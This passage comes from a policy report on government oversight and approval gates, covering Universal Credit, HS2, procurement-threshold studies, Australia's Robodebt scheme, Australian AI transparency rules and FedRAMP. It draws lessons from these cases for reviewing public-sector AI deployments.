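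The spending figures did not reveal the problems either. By April 2013 the programme had spent £425 million against a plan of £431 million, so a Treasury official who looked only at spending would have thought it was on track. The figures showed only that DWP was paying its suppliers at the expected rate, not whether the software would work.

The power to stop the programme was the weakest condition. Iain Duncan Smith, the work and pensions secretary, had made the reform his personal mission. In July 2012 he refused a move to another department, and one of his senior officials thought he would have resigned if he could not carry it through. The gatekeepers were also divided. Danny Alexander, the chief secretary to the Treasury, was one of the programme's main supporters and kept at least some money flowing during the reset. Secrecy protected the programme too, because the MPA did not publish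 its reviews and the public learned little until the first audit came out in September 2013. Stephen Brien, an adviser to Duncan Smith, thinks the government might have stopped the programme if its technical and political crises had come at the same time.

Money already spent on a project makes it harder to refuse, even when officials follow Treasury guidance and ignore sunk costs. Once a department has paid for half a system, finishing it costs less than starting again, so the case for carrying on gets stronger each month the project continues. Large forecast benefits also make almost any pause look expensive. DWP estimated in 2014 that Universal Credit was worth £20.7 billion and that a six-month delay to the digital system would reduce that by £2.3 billion. But 64% of the benefits came from a weighting that counts a pound as worth more to a poorer household.

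### Was the reset a success for central review?

The reset can also be read as central review working, though late. When ministers cut off the money, DWP had spent less than a fifth of the £2.4 billion it planned to invest. According to Timmins (2016), Pitchford advised the government to consider closing the programme if it could not improve progress. Hardly any other government project has been reset like this. The reset also kept the faults away from most of the public. A year later, fewer than 5,000 people were receiving Universal Credit, when the original plan had been for almost a million. Without central review, DWP might have tried to launch nationally in October 2013 with software that could not handle changes of circumstances online or spot likely fraud.

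This is a good argument, and it shows that the reviews achieved something. But the delay was expensive. The planned investment for 2012–13 averaged about £26 million a month, and DWP went on spending for nine months after the MPA had graded its concerns as critical. Some of that work was useful, so the waste was smaller than the total. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, also criticised the remedy, objecting in *Chair's statement* (Hodge, 2014) that running two systems cost hundreds of millions more than waiting for the new one. DWP had estimated the extra cost at £1.9 billion, then recalculated it as £244 million, too late for the auditors to check.

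Much of the later recovery came from changes inside the programme. Sir Robert Walmsley became the board's first independent chair, which made it easier for people to say what was going wrong. Neil Couling ran the programme for a decade from 2014, after five other people had led it in less than four years. Central review forced the programme to change course, but it could not have provided that continuity of leadership.

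### HS2: nine months of approvals, few changes

High Speed 2 (HS2), Britain's high-speed railway, shows that adding approvals does not necessarily make oversight more effective. Decisions were checked by the company building the line, the Department for Transport, the MPA's successor, and finally the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, often one after another. The Office for Value for Money found that this process could take up to nine months, produced few material changes and failed to prevent poor outcomes.

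The poor outcomes make it hard to believe that the company expected scrutiny and submitted sound proposals. Each reviewer may instead have relied on the others to find the faults, though the Office doesn't break down the decisions in a way that would show this. It was also arguing for fewer controls, and nine months was the upper end of the range. The government now plans a single integrated review of HS2's new cost and schedule that will take about three months. That will save time, but the reviewers will find more faults only if they have better information or more freedom to object.

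### When US agencies rate their own risks

The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and publishes risk ratings for major investments on the Federal IT Dashboard website. Each agency's chief information officer sets the ratings. In *IT Dashboard* (October 2026), GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reassessed 53 investments at selected agencies using documents about their risks. Its rating matched the agency's for 27 investments, showed more risk for 24 and less for two.

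The agencies understated the risk of 45% of the investments. If mismatches had been equally likely in either direction, the chance of at least 24 of the 26 understating the risk would have been about 1 in 190,000. Investments in the same agency share a rating process, so the true odds are less extreme, but the agencies clearly tended to understate risk.

This may not have been deliberate. Agencies had not updated 21 of the 53 ratings on time, and two agencies' processes took longer than the quarterly cycle expected by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. If projects tend to get into trouble as they go on, old ratings will usually be too favourable. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) had already urged agencies to consider risks fully when rating their investments, after a review of 17 of them.

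Accurate ratings would help only if someone acted on them. GAO had earlier recommended that OMB improve its oversight of the troubled investments the ratings identify, but OMB has not done so. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported GAO's finding that OMB, citing a lack of resources, no longer conducts the agency reviews the law requires. In April 2026 OMB announced that it was replacing the Dashboard but did not say when the new system would be ready.

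### What carries over to AI safety

An AI gatekeeper that relies on deployers' own risk ratings should expect some to be too low and out of date. It can correct for this by rechecking a sample against the underlying test results, as GAO did with the risk documents. It can also interview engineers in confidence, as the MPA did at Warrington. It needs a rule for when a deployer ignores a finding, such as suspending approval until the deployer has fixed every critical fault. DWP could leave two-thirds of its recommendations unfinished for months because there was no automatic consequence.

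The later roll-out of Universal Credit is also worth copying. The digital service began in 2014 in a small part of Sutton, with 24 claimants and more than 100 people monitoring them and the IT. DWP then added places and types of claimant in stages. An AI deployer could expand in the same way, with the gatekeeper using the evidence from each stage to decide whether to approve the next.

A failing IT project eventually becomes visible when it misses its launch date, whatever its managers report. But an unsafe AI system can launch on time, stay within budget and process cases quickly while making harmful errors about a minority of people. Australia's automated debt scheme, Robodebt, passed its checks although it was unlawful.

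Universal Credit had faults of this kind too, and they emerged after the programme had recovered. By 2018 the auditors thought DWP was managing it better, but found that four in ten claimants on the newer service were in financial difficulty. They gave no comparable figure for the old benefits, so the new system may not have caused all of this. DWP did not accept that Universal Credit had caused hardship, because claimants could take advances on their payments. The earlier central reviews had mostly assessed whether DWP could build the service, which would not reveal that claimants were waiting weeks for a first payment.

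The Treasury also has its own reason to examine projects closely, because it bears the cost when they waste money. But when an AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the loss falls on that person, and the gatekeeper may hear of it only through complaints or the courts.

Late review is also riskier for AI. More than two years passed between the announcement of Universal Credit and its first claimant, so reviewers could be 15 months late and still act before the old software reached many people. But a department can give an AI assistant to thousands of staff in a day.

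## Purchasing thresholds: what contract records and a field experiment show

The Universal Credit case cannot show how much difference central review made, because nobody can run the programme again without it. Purchasing rules provide better evidence. Many governments apply stricter rules to contracts above a set value, so economists can see what officials do when contracts are near that value, and what changes when a government moves it. In Pakistan, researchers also ran an experiment that gave randomly chosen officials more freedom from their auditors.

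Under most of these rules, a buyer whose contract is above the limit has to hold an open competition or do more paperwork, but doesn't need a central official's approval. The choice is still similar to the one an approval rule creates, because the buyer can either accept the scrutiny or keep the contract small enough to avoid it.

### How to count the contracts that moved

If buyers ignored the limit, the number of contracts would change gradually with their value. When far more contracts than expected fall just below the limit and too few fall just above it, a pattern economists call bunching, buyers have probably adjusted values to avoid scrutiny.

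Here is an example with invented numbers, in which purchases of £100,000 or more need central approval:

| Contract value | Expected contracts | Actual contracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| £85,000 to £90,000 | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| £90,000 to £95,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| £95,000 to £100,000 | 47 | 83 | +36 |
| £100,000 to £105,000 | 44 | 16 | −28 |
| £105,000 to £110,000 | 41 | 25 | −16 |
| £110,000 to £115,000 | 38 | 38 | 0 |

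An analyst estimates the expected number of contracts in each band near the limit by extending the trend from bands well away from it, where the count falls by three with each £5,000 step. The band just below the limit has 36 more contracts than the expected 47. The ratio of extra to expected contracts, 36 ÷ 47 = 0.77, is called the excess mass. The two bands above the limit have 44 fewer contracts than expected. If buyers moved 36 of the missing contracts below the limit, they probably abandoned the other eight purchases because approval was not worth the trouble.

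The method cannot identify which 36 of the 83 contracts buyers moved, or how they did it. Some buyers may have bargained the price down or bought less, and others may have recorded a lower estimate. People also like round numbers, so a few extra contracts at £100,000 would be normal even without a rule. The method also misses some avoidance, such as splitting a £140,000 purchase into two of £70,000, which adds nothing to the band just below the limit.

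### Czech officials and the firms they invited

Until July 2006, Czech public bodies had to award contracts through procedures open to any firm. A reform then let officials choose which firms could bid, as long as they invited at least five and the contract's anticipated value was below a limit. The limit was 20 million Czech crowns, about $1 million, for construction and lower for goods and services. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studies how officials responded. Palguta's doctoral dissertation, *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules* (2016), gives a fuller account, covering more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010 worth about $52 billion.

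The public body set the anticipated value itself. Its engineers worked from standard costs, but these varied between bodies and nobody enforced them. Firms could also bid more than the anticipated value. An official could therefore value a 21 million crown project at 19.9 million, invite five firms and still pay the full price.

The economists counted contracts in bands of 250,000 crowns and looked for extra ones in the three bands below the limit. The last column here converts their estimates into a ratio:

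| Type of contract | Extra contracts | Excess mass (multiple of one normal band) | Actual contracts as a multiple of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 581 | 9.35 | about 4.1 |
| Services | 501 | 3.03 | about 2.0 |
| Goods | 282 | 2.00 | about 1.7 |

The pattern matches where officials have more room to adjust the estimate. They can look up what a computer should cost in a price list, but the right price for a bridge repair or a consultant's advice is much harder to determine. In total, the extra contracts made up about 11% of all those that officials awarded by the new procedure.

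Round numbers explain some of this, since contracts already clustered around whole millions before the reform. The economists therefore also compared the figures with the pre-reform pattern. By this more cautious method, the number of contracts in the band just below the limit still rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. The spike in construction contracts also stayed at exactly 20 million crowns until 2010, while building prices rose. If public bodies had merely needed many projects of that size, the spike should have moved up with prices.

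The reform also changed which firms won contracts. Czech law allowed companies to issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them and leave no record of the owner, so an official could secretly own part of a company and award it a contract. After the reform, the chance that an anonymously owned firm won a construction contract just below the limit rose by about three percentage points, roughly a threefold increase. The rise was just over one point for services, and there was no clear change for goods.

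Among winners just below the limit, anonymous firms also charged more relative to the anticipated value than other firms did, by 8.9 percentage points in construction and 6.3 points in services. This looks like favouritism but does not prove overcharging, because even a fair price would look high if officials understated contract values more often when the work went to anonymous firms. The records also lack information on the quality of the work, so Palguta could not calculate the overall loss to the public.

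### Where lighter rules improved results

In the United States, federal officers can use simplified procedures, such as working from informal quotations, for contracts below a set limit. Above that limit, they have to write an evaluation plan, score proposals against it and handle formal protests from losing firms. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, examined what happened when the government raised the limit from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal 2011. The study uses contract records from 2006 to 2016 and excludes research contracts.

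Contracts had clustered just below $100,000. After the change, the cluster moved to $150,000 over about a year. Splitting purchases does not seem to explain the clustering. The pattern was almost the same among offices that bought only once from a given firm that year. The number of contracts also rose after the change, but it should have fallen if officers had been splitting purchases and no longer needed to.

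Carril estimates that the higher limit led to about 4,100 additional contracts a year and more than $500 million in extra spending. Like the eight missing purchases in the invented example, these were purchases that the stricter rules had discouraged.

Contracts between $100,000 and $150,000, which newly qualified for simplified treatment, also ran more smoothly. Cost overruns fell by about $2,800 per contract, or 32%, and delays by 5.7 days, or 7%. Officers cancelled fewer contracts and changed fewer after signing. A combined quality index improved by only about 0.03 standard deviations, but all five of its components improved.

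The contracts in that range differed before and after the change, which could have distorted the comparison. Carril's best response is that average quality just below $100,000 barely changed when the bunched contracts left, so those contracts were probably not unusual.

Carril then built a model with two kinds of officer. Aligned officers want what their agency wants, and misaligned ones overpay because they are corrupt or lazy. The model fits the data best if aligned officers handle about 82% of transactions and the stricter rules cost the two parties an average of $12,800 per contract. In the model, the best limit is $345,000. Carril inferred the 82% from contract performance, since nobody observed the officers' motives.

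Italy is a harder test, because its rules are strict and its perceived corruption is high for a rich country. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) examines public works from 2000 to 2005, when officials could more easily restrict bidding to invited firms on contracts below limits of €200,000 and €300,000. Bodies run by appointed officials, such as ministries and the road authority, kept many contracts just under the limits. Municipalities and provinces, which have elected leaders, did not, perhaps because a scandal would lose those leaders votes.

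The officials who bent the rules mostly got better results. The works they manipulated finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller overruns, and went to suppliers at less risk of financial failure. After a 2006 reform moved the limits and so reduced officials' discretion, results worsened, especially in the bodies with appointed officials.

Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020) tested for corruption more directly in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* by matching more than 200,000 Italian works auctions to a confidential list of people whom the domestic intelligence agency suspected of crimes. Legislators had raised the limit for negotiated awards, in which officials invite the bidders, from €300,000 to €1 million by 2011. The share of auctions using this procedure grew from 10% in 2006 to 60% in 2012. The economists calculate that this increased the share of contracts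 won by suspect firms by only 0.05%, while delays fell by 14%.

The corruption risk was concentrated in auctions where officials invited fewer firms than the rules required, which suspect firms were 11% more likely to win. Officials under suspicion also chose the riskier types of auction more often. Suspicion is an imperfect measure of corruption because it leaves out corrupt firms that nobody has investigated.

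### The experiment in Punjab

In all these studies, officials chose which contracts to keep small, so the contracts on either side of a limit may differ in ways the records do not show. Random assignment avoids this problem. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought everyday goods such as stationery for public offices.

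Normally, government auditors had to approve an officer's purchases before payment, and they could delay them by asking for more documents. The researchers gave one group of officers more autonomy through a larger sum of cash they could spend without the auditors' prior approval and a list of the documents the auditors were entitled to demand. A second group could earn bonuses for good value, a third received both the autonomy and the bonuses, and a fourth continued under the usual rules.

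Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall but lowered prices where the auditor approved purchases promptly.

These results are consistent. If the auditor delays approval, an officer who works harder for a bonus still has to wait, and suppliers who expect late payment have reason to charge more. Freeing the officer from the auditor removes that cost. If the auditor is prompt, the officer's effort matters more, and a bonus can increase it. The approval step was therefore costly partly because of how the approvers behaved, which a study of the officers alone would have missed.

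Because the researchers also recorded what officers in every group paid, the experiment shows what happens when officials need less permission but someone measures the results. British departments gained similar freedom over technology in April 2026, mostly without agreed measures of outcomes.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement comes partly from differences in the data. The Czech records show prices and owners but not delays or quality, while the American ones show delays and overruns but not who secretly benefits. In Italy, Coviello and colleagues found that manipulated contracts went repeatedly to the same suppliers and finished faster. A researcher with only the Czech type of data would have seen the repeated awards and suspected favouritism. The Czech contracts may also have finished faster, but the records can't confirm this.

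The officials differ too. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that freedom works well when subordinates know more than their superiors and want roughly the same things. In 2011 the World Economic Forum ranked the Czech Republic 123rd of 142 countries on avoiding favouritism by officials, so more of its officials may have used their freedom for their own benefit. But the Italian results show that a country's level of corruption cannot explain everything. Coviello and colleagues suggest that Italy's heavier monitoring helped, and the work on suspect firms points to real competition among the invited bidders. Czech officials also had to invite at least five firms, but they could choose all five themselves.

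The effect of giving officials more discretion also depends on the size of the purchase. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chile made it easier for officials to buy directly from a chosen supplier. Villalba Ortega (2026), in *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization, Efficiency, and Rent-Seeking*, found that purchases went through much faster and that prices for small contracts stayed stable. But prices for larger contracts rose, and contracts bunched just below the new limit. The net loss was about $99 million. A government could reasonably let officials make small purchases freely and still check large ones.

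### From stationery to safety rules

These findings are a good argument against making officials ask permission for routine purchases, but a much weaker one against safety gates, because the buyer bears the loss from a bad purchase but often not the harm from an unsafe system. In Carril's model, an aligned officer wants exactly what the agency wants, so if the agency ignores harm to the public, a perfectly aligned officer will too. Carril judges the best limit from the government's point of view because the data do not measure what citizens gain or lose.

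Safety rules exist mainly to prevent rare, severe failures, which average results can hide. Suppose, in another invented example, that removing a safety gate lets 1,000 AI systems start a month earlier and saves departments £2,000 on each. One system is faulty and wrongly takes £5 million from benefit claimants, so the public is £3 million worse off overall. A study of prices, delays and overruns would still find an improvement, because every project, including the faulty one, started early and saved its department money.

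Bad purchases are also much easier to find afterwards than wrong decisions about benefit claimants. Anyone can compare what two offices paid for the same paper, so a government can drop prior approval and punish overspending later. For benefit decisions, later checks can replace prior safety approval only if somebody is measuring the errors.

A nurse may still understand the risks of a triage tool better than a reviewer in the capital, just as a procurement officer knows the local suppliers. But the nurse's knowledge protects patients only if she has the authority to reject the tool, and her managers may want it because it saves money.

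The evidence on bunching applies more directly, because it concerns how people respond to a limit, whatever the limit is for. If an AI rule applied only to systems that affect at least 10,000 people, some deployers would probably estimate 9,500. The gatekeeper could look for a spike in estimates just below the limit and check those cases first. In the Czech data, about three-quarters of construction contracts just below the limit were extra, compared with 11% of all contracts that used the new procedure. For this reason, Palguta and Pertold recommend their method to auditors with limited resources.

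This works only for numerical thresholds. Answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI plays a significant part in a decision, can't cluster near a cutoff. For rules that depend on such a question, a gatekeeper could check whether the share of "yes" answers drops after the rule takes effect.

The Punjab results also suggest that a safety gate should set a deadline for reviewers, because slow reviews delay deployers without making anyone safer. If reviewers miss the deadline, the request should not be approved automatically, because that would encourage deployers with doubtful systems to submit them when reviewers were busiest.

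## Robodebt: an unlawful automated scheme that passed its checks

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits, many of whom owed nothing. Before it began, government lawyers warned that its way of calculating income might not comply with the law on benefits, but the scheme ran for more than four years.

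The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid the benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. All amounts are in Australian dollars.

### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), and employers reported annual totals to the tax office. DHS had compared the two for years, and its officials investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

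Robodebt was to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years, or about 289,000 for each year. Recipients got a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the total, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and demanded repayment of any excess, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

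Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar over $100 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. A woman works for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the second half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer reports paying her $26,000 for the year.

| Per fortnight | First half (13 fortnights) | Second half (13 fortnights) |
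|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | None, as she made no claim | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $450 |

The calculation for the whole year is:

apparent debt = 13 × 0.5 × ($26,000 ÷ 26 − $100) = $5,850

With the penalty, the government would demand $6,435 of the $6,500 she had received, although she had been entitled to all of it.

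The method also went wrong for people with irregular work. Someone who earned $2,000 every other fortnight and nothing in between would be due $500 in benefits for every two fortnights, but averaging would put the amount at $100. With small earnings, the error could favour the recipient. Someone who earned $200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose $50 of benefit, but averaging the earnings to $100 a fortnight would show no reduction.

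These work patterns were ordinary. According to the policy blog Austaxpolicy, about 500,000 people joined the main unemployment benefit during 2015–16 and 325,000 left it.

Robodebt did not use machine learning. It applied a fixed rule that anyone could check with a calculator, so a gatekeeper needed only an accurate description of the rule to see the problem.

### The warning before approval

When DHS first proposed the idea in late 2014, DSS consulted its own lawyers. They advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. David Mason, a DSS policy official, was more direct in an email quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, calling the proposal "flawed" because its method "does not accord with legislation".

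The first review had found the fault, but the lawyers could only advise. According to LSJ, a legal magazine, the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed the written advice to DHS at the time, although DSS repeatedly told DHS in early 2015 that the law would have to change. In February 2015 DHS told Scott Morrison, the social services minister, in a briefing note that DSS thought the scheme needed legislation. He agreed that DHS should develop the proposal and work with DSS on the policy and legal changes needed.

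### What Cabinet approved

Eleven days after Morrison signed the note, officials had drafted a budget proposal stating that the scheme needed no legislation. They left out averaging and the legal risk, and falsely stated that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income. Morrison submitted the proposal to the Cabinet committee that reviews spending, as one of 51 from his portfolio. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015, with nothing in the proposal to prompt a question about averaging.

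The warning about Robodebt disappeared as the proposal moved up, whereas Universal Credit's reviewers repeated their warnings more strongly each time. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains part of this. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officers while they prepared the submission. It cleared four other people referred by the Royal Commission, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

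The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought DHS had dropped averaging. The proposal still contained all 866,857 reviews, and the expected gross savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. A budget official who compared the two documents could have asked why a supposed change of method had reduced the savings so little. Officials also had a reason to avoid asking for legislation, because Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had already received benefits.

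The budget process tested the savings estimate no better than it tested the scheme's legality. The estimate came to about $1,270 per case, but a mismatch in the data did not necessarily mean that anyone had been overpaid. Officials had already reviewed the most suspicious files for each of those years and had probably recovered most of the money. The Royal Commission later recommended that departments give the finance ministry their data and assumptions so that it can test such estimates. It also recommended that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully and include any legal advice on that question.

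The 2015 pilots gave DHS one more chance to find the problem before launch. Only about 40% of recipients made contact, which meant averaging would probably determine the outcome for most people, but nobody evaluated the pilots properly. In September 2016 DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 76% of the people it had processed, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

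### The Ombudsman had both legal opinions

That winter the press ran many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry. DSS obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers that officials could use averaging "as a last resort", but the lawyer cited no statute or case. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a DHS lawyer, told a colleague the arguments for averaging were weak and urged the department to seek outside advice.

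DSS gave the Ombudsman the new advice but withheld the 2014 advice. When investigators pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed it over and said the old objection no longer applied because DHS had since changed the process to let recipients correct the figures. But that option had been part of the proposal from the start. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her or Withnell to prosecutors because key admissions they had made were not admissible in a criminal trial.

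But deception explains only part of the result. The Ombudsman's office had two contradictory opinions and a weak explanation for the difference. It had also drafted a passage on whether the scheme was legal, but left it out of the report it published in April 2017. DHS staff contributed a good deal to that report, which concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission found that the investigation "did more harm than good" and gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy".

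For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report to journalists, opposition politicians and a critical Senate committee. The Ombudsman's inquiry had made the scheme harder to challenge than it would have been without one. A sequence of checks can fail in this way because later reviewers may treat an earlier mistaken approval as evidence that a system is sound.

### Rulings that changed one case at a time

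Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members cancelled debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned in a given fortnight. DHS had to follow each ruling in that person's case, so it found other evidence for their debt and kept using averaging for everyone else. An appeal might have produced a ruling with wider effect, but DHS did not appeal. It also did not refer the decisions to DSS, although the two departments' arrangements required it to. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily use them.

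One decision did reach DSS in 2018, along with a critical article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. DSS asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm's draft concluded that the department could not determine entitlement by averaging. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

Two recipients then went to the Federal Court, in *Masterton* and *Amato*. In *Masterton*, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. In November, almost exactly five years after Mason's email, the government stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts and settled *Amato*, with a court declaration that averages were not sufficient proof.

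### The cost

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020, which led to $112 million in compensation. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* found that 54% of the recipients of that compensation received less than $300. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, subject to court approval. RNZ (2025) put total repayments and compensation at $2.4 billion, and reported the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

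The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. Bill Shorten, the minister who received the report, quoted its estimate that the government had spent about $971 million on implementing, administering and otherwise dealing with the scheme (Shorten, in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*).

### What Australia asks of agencies that use AI

Australia has no specific law on federal agencies' use of AI. The main rules are in the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) from the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on technology. The first version, from September 2024, required most agencies to appoint an official accountable for AI and, by February 2025, to publish an AI transparency statement. Each statement covers a whole agency in general terms, whereas a British transparency record describes a single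 tool. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and corporate public bodies need not comply.

A revised version of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and added duties for individual uses of AI. Agencies must keep a register of the uses the policy covers and send it to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) every six months. Under the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*, they decide for themselves whether a use is covered and how risky it is, and they have until 30 April 2027 to do this for systems they already run. An agency must put a board or senior executive in charge of a high-risk use and review the use every year. It does not have to report the use to the DTA until it has decided to deploy it.

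In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a committee of six senior officials to review proposed AI uses that remain high-risk after safeguards, before agencies deploy them. Its advice is not binding, so Australia has central review of government AI but no central approval step that can block a deployment.

### Were the transparency statements any use?

In August 2025 researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, began looking for the statements. They started with automated Google searches, as a determined member of the public might, then went through the websites of 198 federal bodies and found links to 101 statements (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, *AI Transparency in Practice*, 2026).

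In November the DTA sent the researchers its own list of 92 bodies. They understood that the DTA considered all 92 bound by the policy and compliant, but one, the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, had ceased operating in 2014. After combining the lists, the researchers had 110 statements, some of them voluntary. They could find no statement for another 30 bodies that might be bound.

The compliance rate depends on which bodies the policy binds. By the DTA's count, it was 100%. If the policy also bound all 30 missing bodies, the rate would be 92 out of 122, or 75%. The true figure is probably in between, because some of the 30, such as the Reserve Bank, have a good argument for independence.

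The researchers also read all 110 statements. Fourteen agencies wrote that they did not use AI, and in five cases the researchers could not tell whether the agency used it. Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, including seven from agencies that used AI. In eleven statements, the agency did not state that it had appointed an accountable official.

Another 19 repeated or paraphrased the official standard. The Treasury, for example, wrote that it had no uses of AI that the public might deal with directly or be significantly affected by "without human intervention". That could mean the public never encounters its AI, the effects are minor, or the effects are serious but a person checks the output. The researchers blame the standard, which combines these questions in a single requirement. Agencies also borrow from each other. ANU Cybernetics, which tracks the statements, found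 one department's passage on public impact in 14 other agencies' statements.

Weatherall and colleagues point out that neither the policy nor the standard sets any consequence for an agency that publishes nothing, or nothing useful, and that courts have been reluctant to treat a breach of policy as grounds for a legal challenge. They recommended a central list of statements and a basic check of their content.

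The government acted on the first recommendation. In March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published a central register and stated that all 94 agencies subject to the standard had met their publishing obligations and that 20 more were publishing voluntarily. It added that it was briefing officials on how to improve the statements, though agencies remain responsible for what they write.

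### Automated decisions that are not AI

An AI policy might not have covered Robodebt, because its calculation, dividing a number by 26, hardly counts as artificial intelligence. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information, therefore looked at automated decisions more broadly in its January 2026 review, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. It identified 23 agencies with legal authority to let computer programs make decisions, then searched their websites to see whether the public could find out if they did so.

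Four agencies disclosed that they used automated decisions, nine mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it. Some of those ten may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency with authority to automate decisions may not use it, and the OAIC did not ask them. But the OAIC found outside evidence that at least two agencies were automating decisions without disclosing it. One of them said in its AI statement that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically.

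The OAIC did not criticise any agency by name. It promised clearer guidance and published revised guidelines in July 2026. During the consultation, the Department of Education supported transparency in principle but warned about the administrative burden. The Freedom of Information Act gives individuals some protection, because an agency must not disadvantage people under an unpublished rule if knowing the rule would have let them lawfully avoid the harm.

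From 10 December 2026, privacy law will also require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people. This duty is not limited to AI, so it would probably cover a scheme like Robodebt. The agency would still write the description itself, as DHS officials did when they told Cabinet that the way income was assessed would not change.

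## FedRAMP: one security approval for cloud services across US agencies

In the Robodebt case, later reviewers relied on an earlier approval that was wrong. The United States has made relying on earlier approvals official policy for cloud services, the software and computing power that agencies rent over the internet. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), one security review can serve the whole government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created the programme in 2011, when each agency was vetting cloud services for itself. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, runs it.

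FedRAMP reviewers assess a cloud service's security and do not test an AI model's answers. But agencies get many of their AI tools as cloud services, so FedRAMP is one of the few central reviews those tools have to pass.

### How one approval serves many agencies

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) describes the traditional process, in which a provider first determines its service's baseline, the minimum set of security controls required. The baseline depends on how much harm a leak, corruption or loss of the data would do. A service is low impact if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Health, financial and law enforcement systems are usually high impact.

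The provider then hires an outside firm to test the controls. The results go into a package with a security plan, a list of which controls the provider handles and which the agency handles, and a schedule for fixing weaknesses. An agency could sponsor the service by reviewing this package and sending it to FedRAMP for a final check. Or a board of technology chiefs from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and GSA could issue a provisional approval. Either way, other agencies could reuse the package.

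Each agency still has to read the provider's FedRAMP security package, sign its own authorisation to operate, and run the controls that are its own responsibility. To keep security from slipping after approval, the provider has to retest core controls at least once a year, which FedRAMP calls continuous monitoring.

GAO examined ten agency systems that relied on approved services. Only three had complete summaries of their control tests, and nine had security plans that did not fully describe the controls. The sample was small and GAO did not treat it as representative, but similar problems persist. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reported that GAO had told the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring.

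### Services that never came to the gate

OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP for nearly all cloud services by June 2014. When GAO surveyed 24 large agencies in 2018, 15 reported using services that FedRAMP had not approved. One unnamed agency used 90 of them, and the other 14 used 157 in total, an average of about 11 each. Seven agencies used only approved services, and two did not answer. In a separate survey, 31 of the 47 providers that replied said agencies had used their unapproved services in fiscal 2017.

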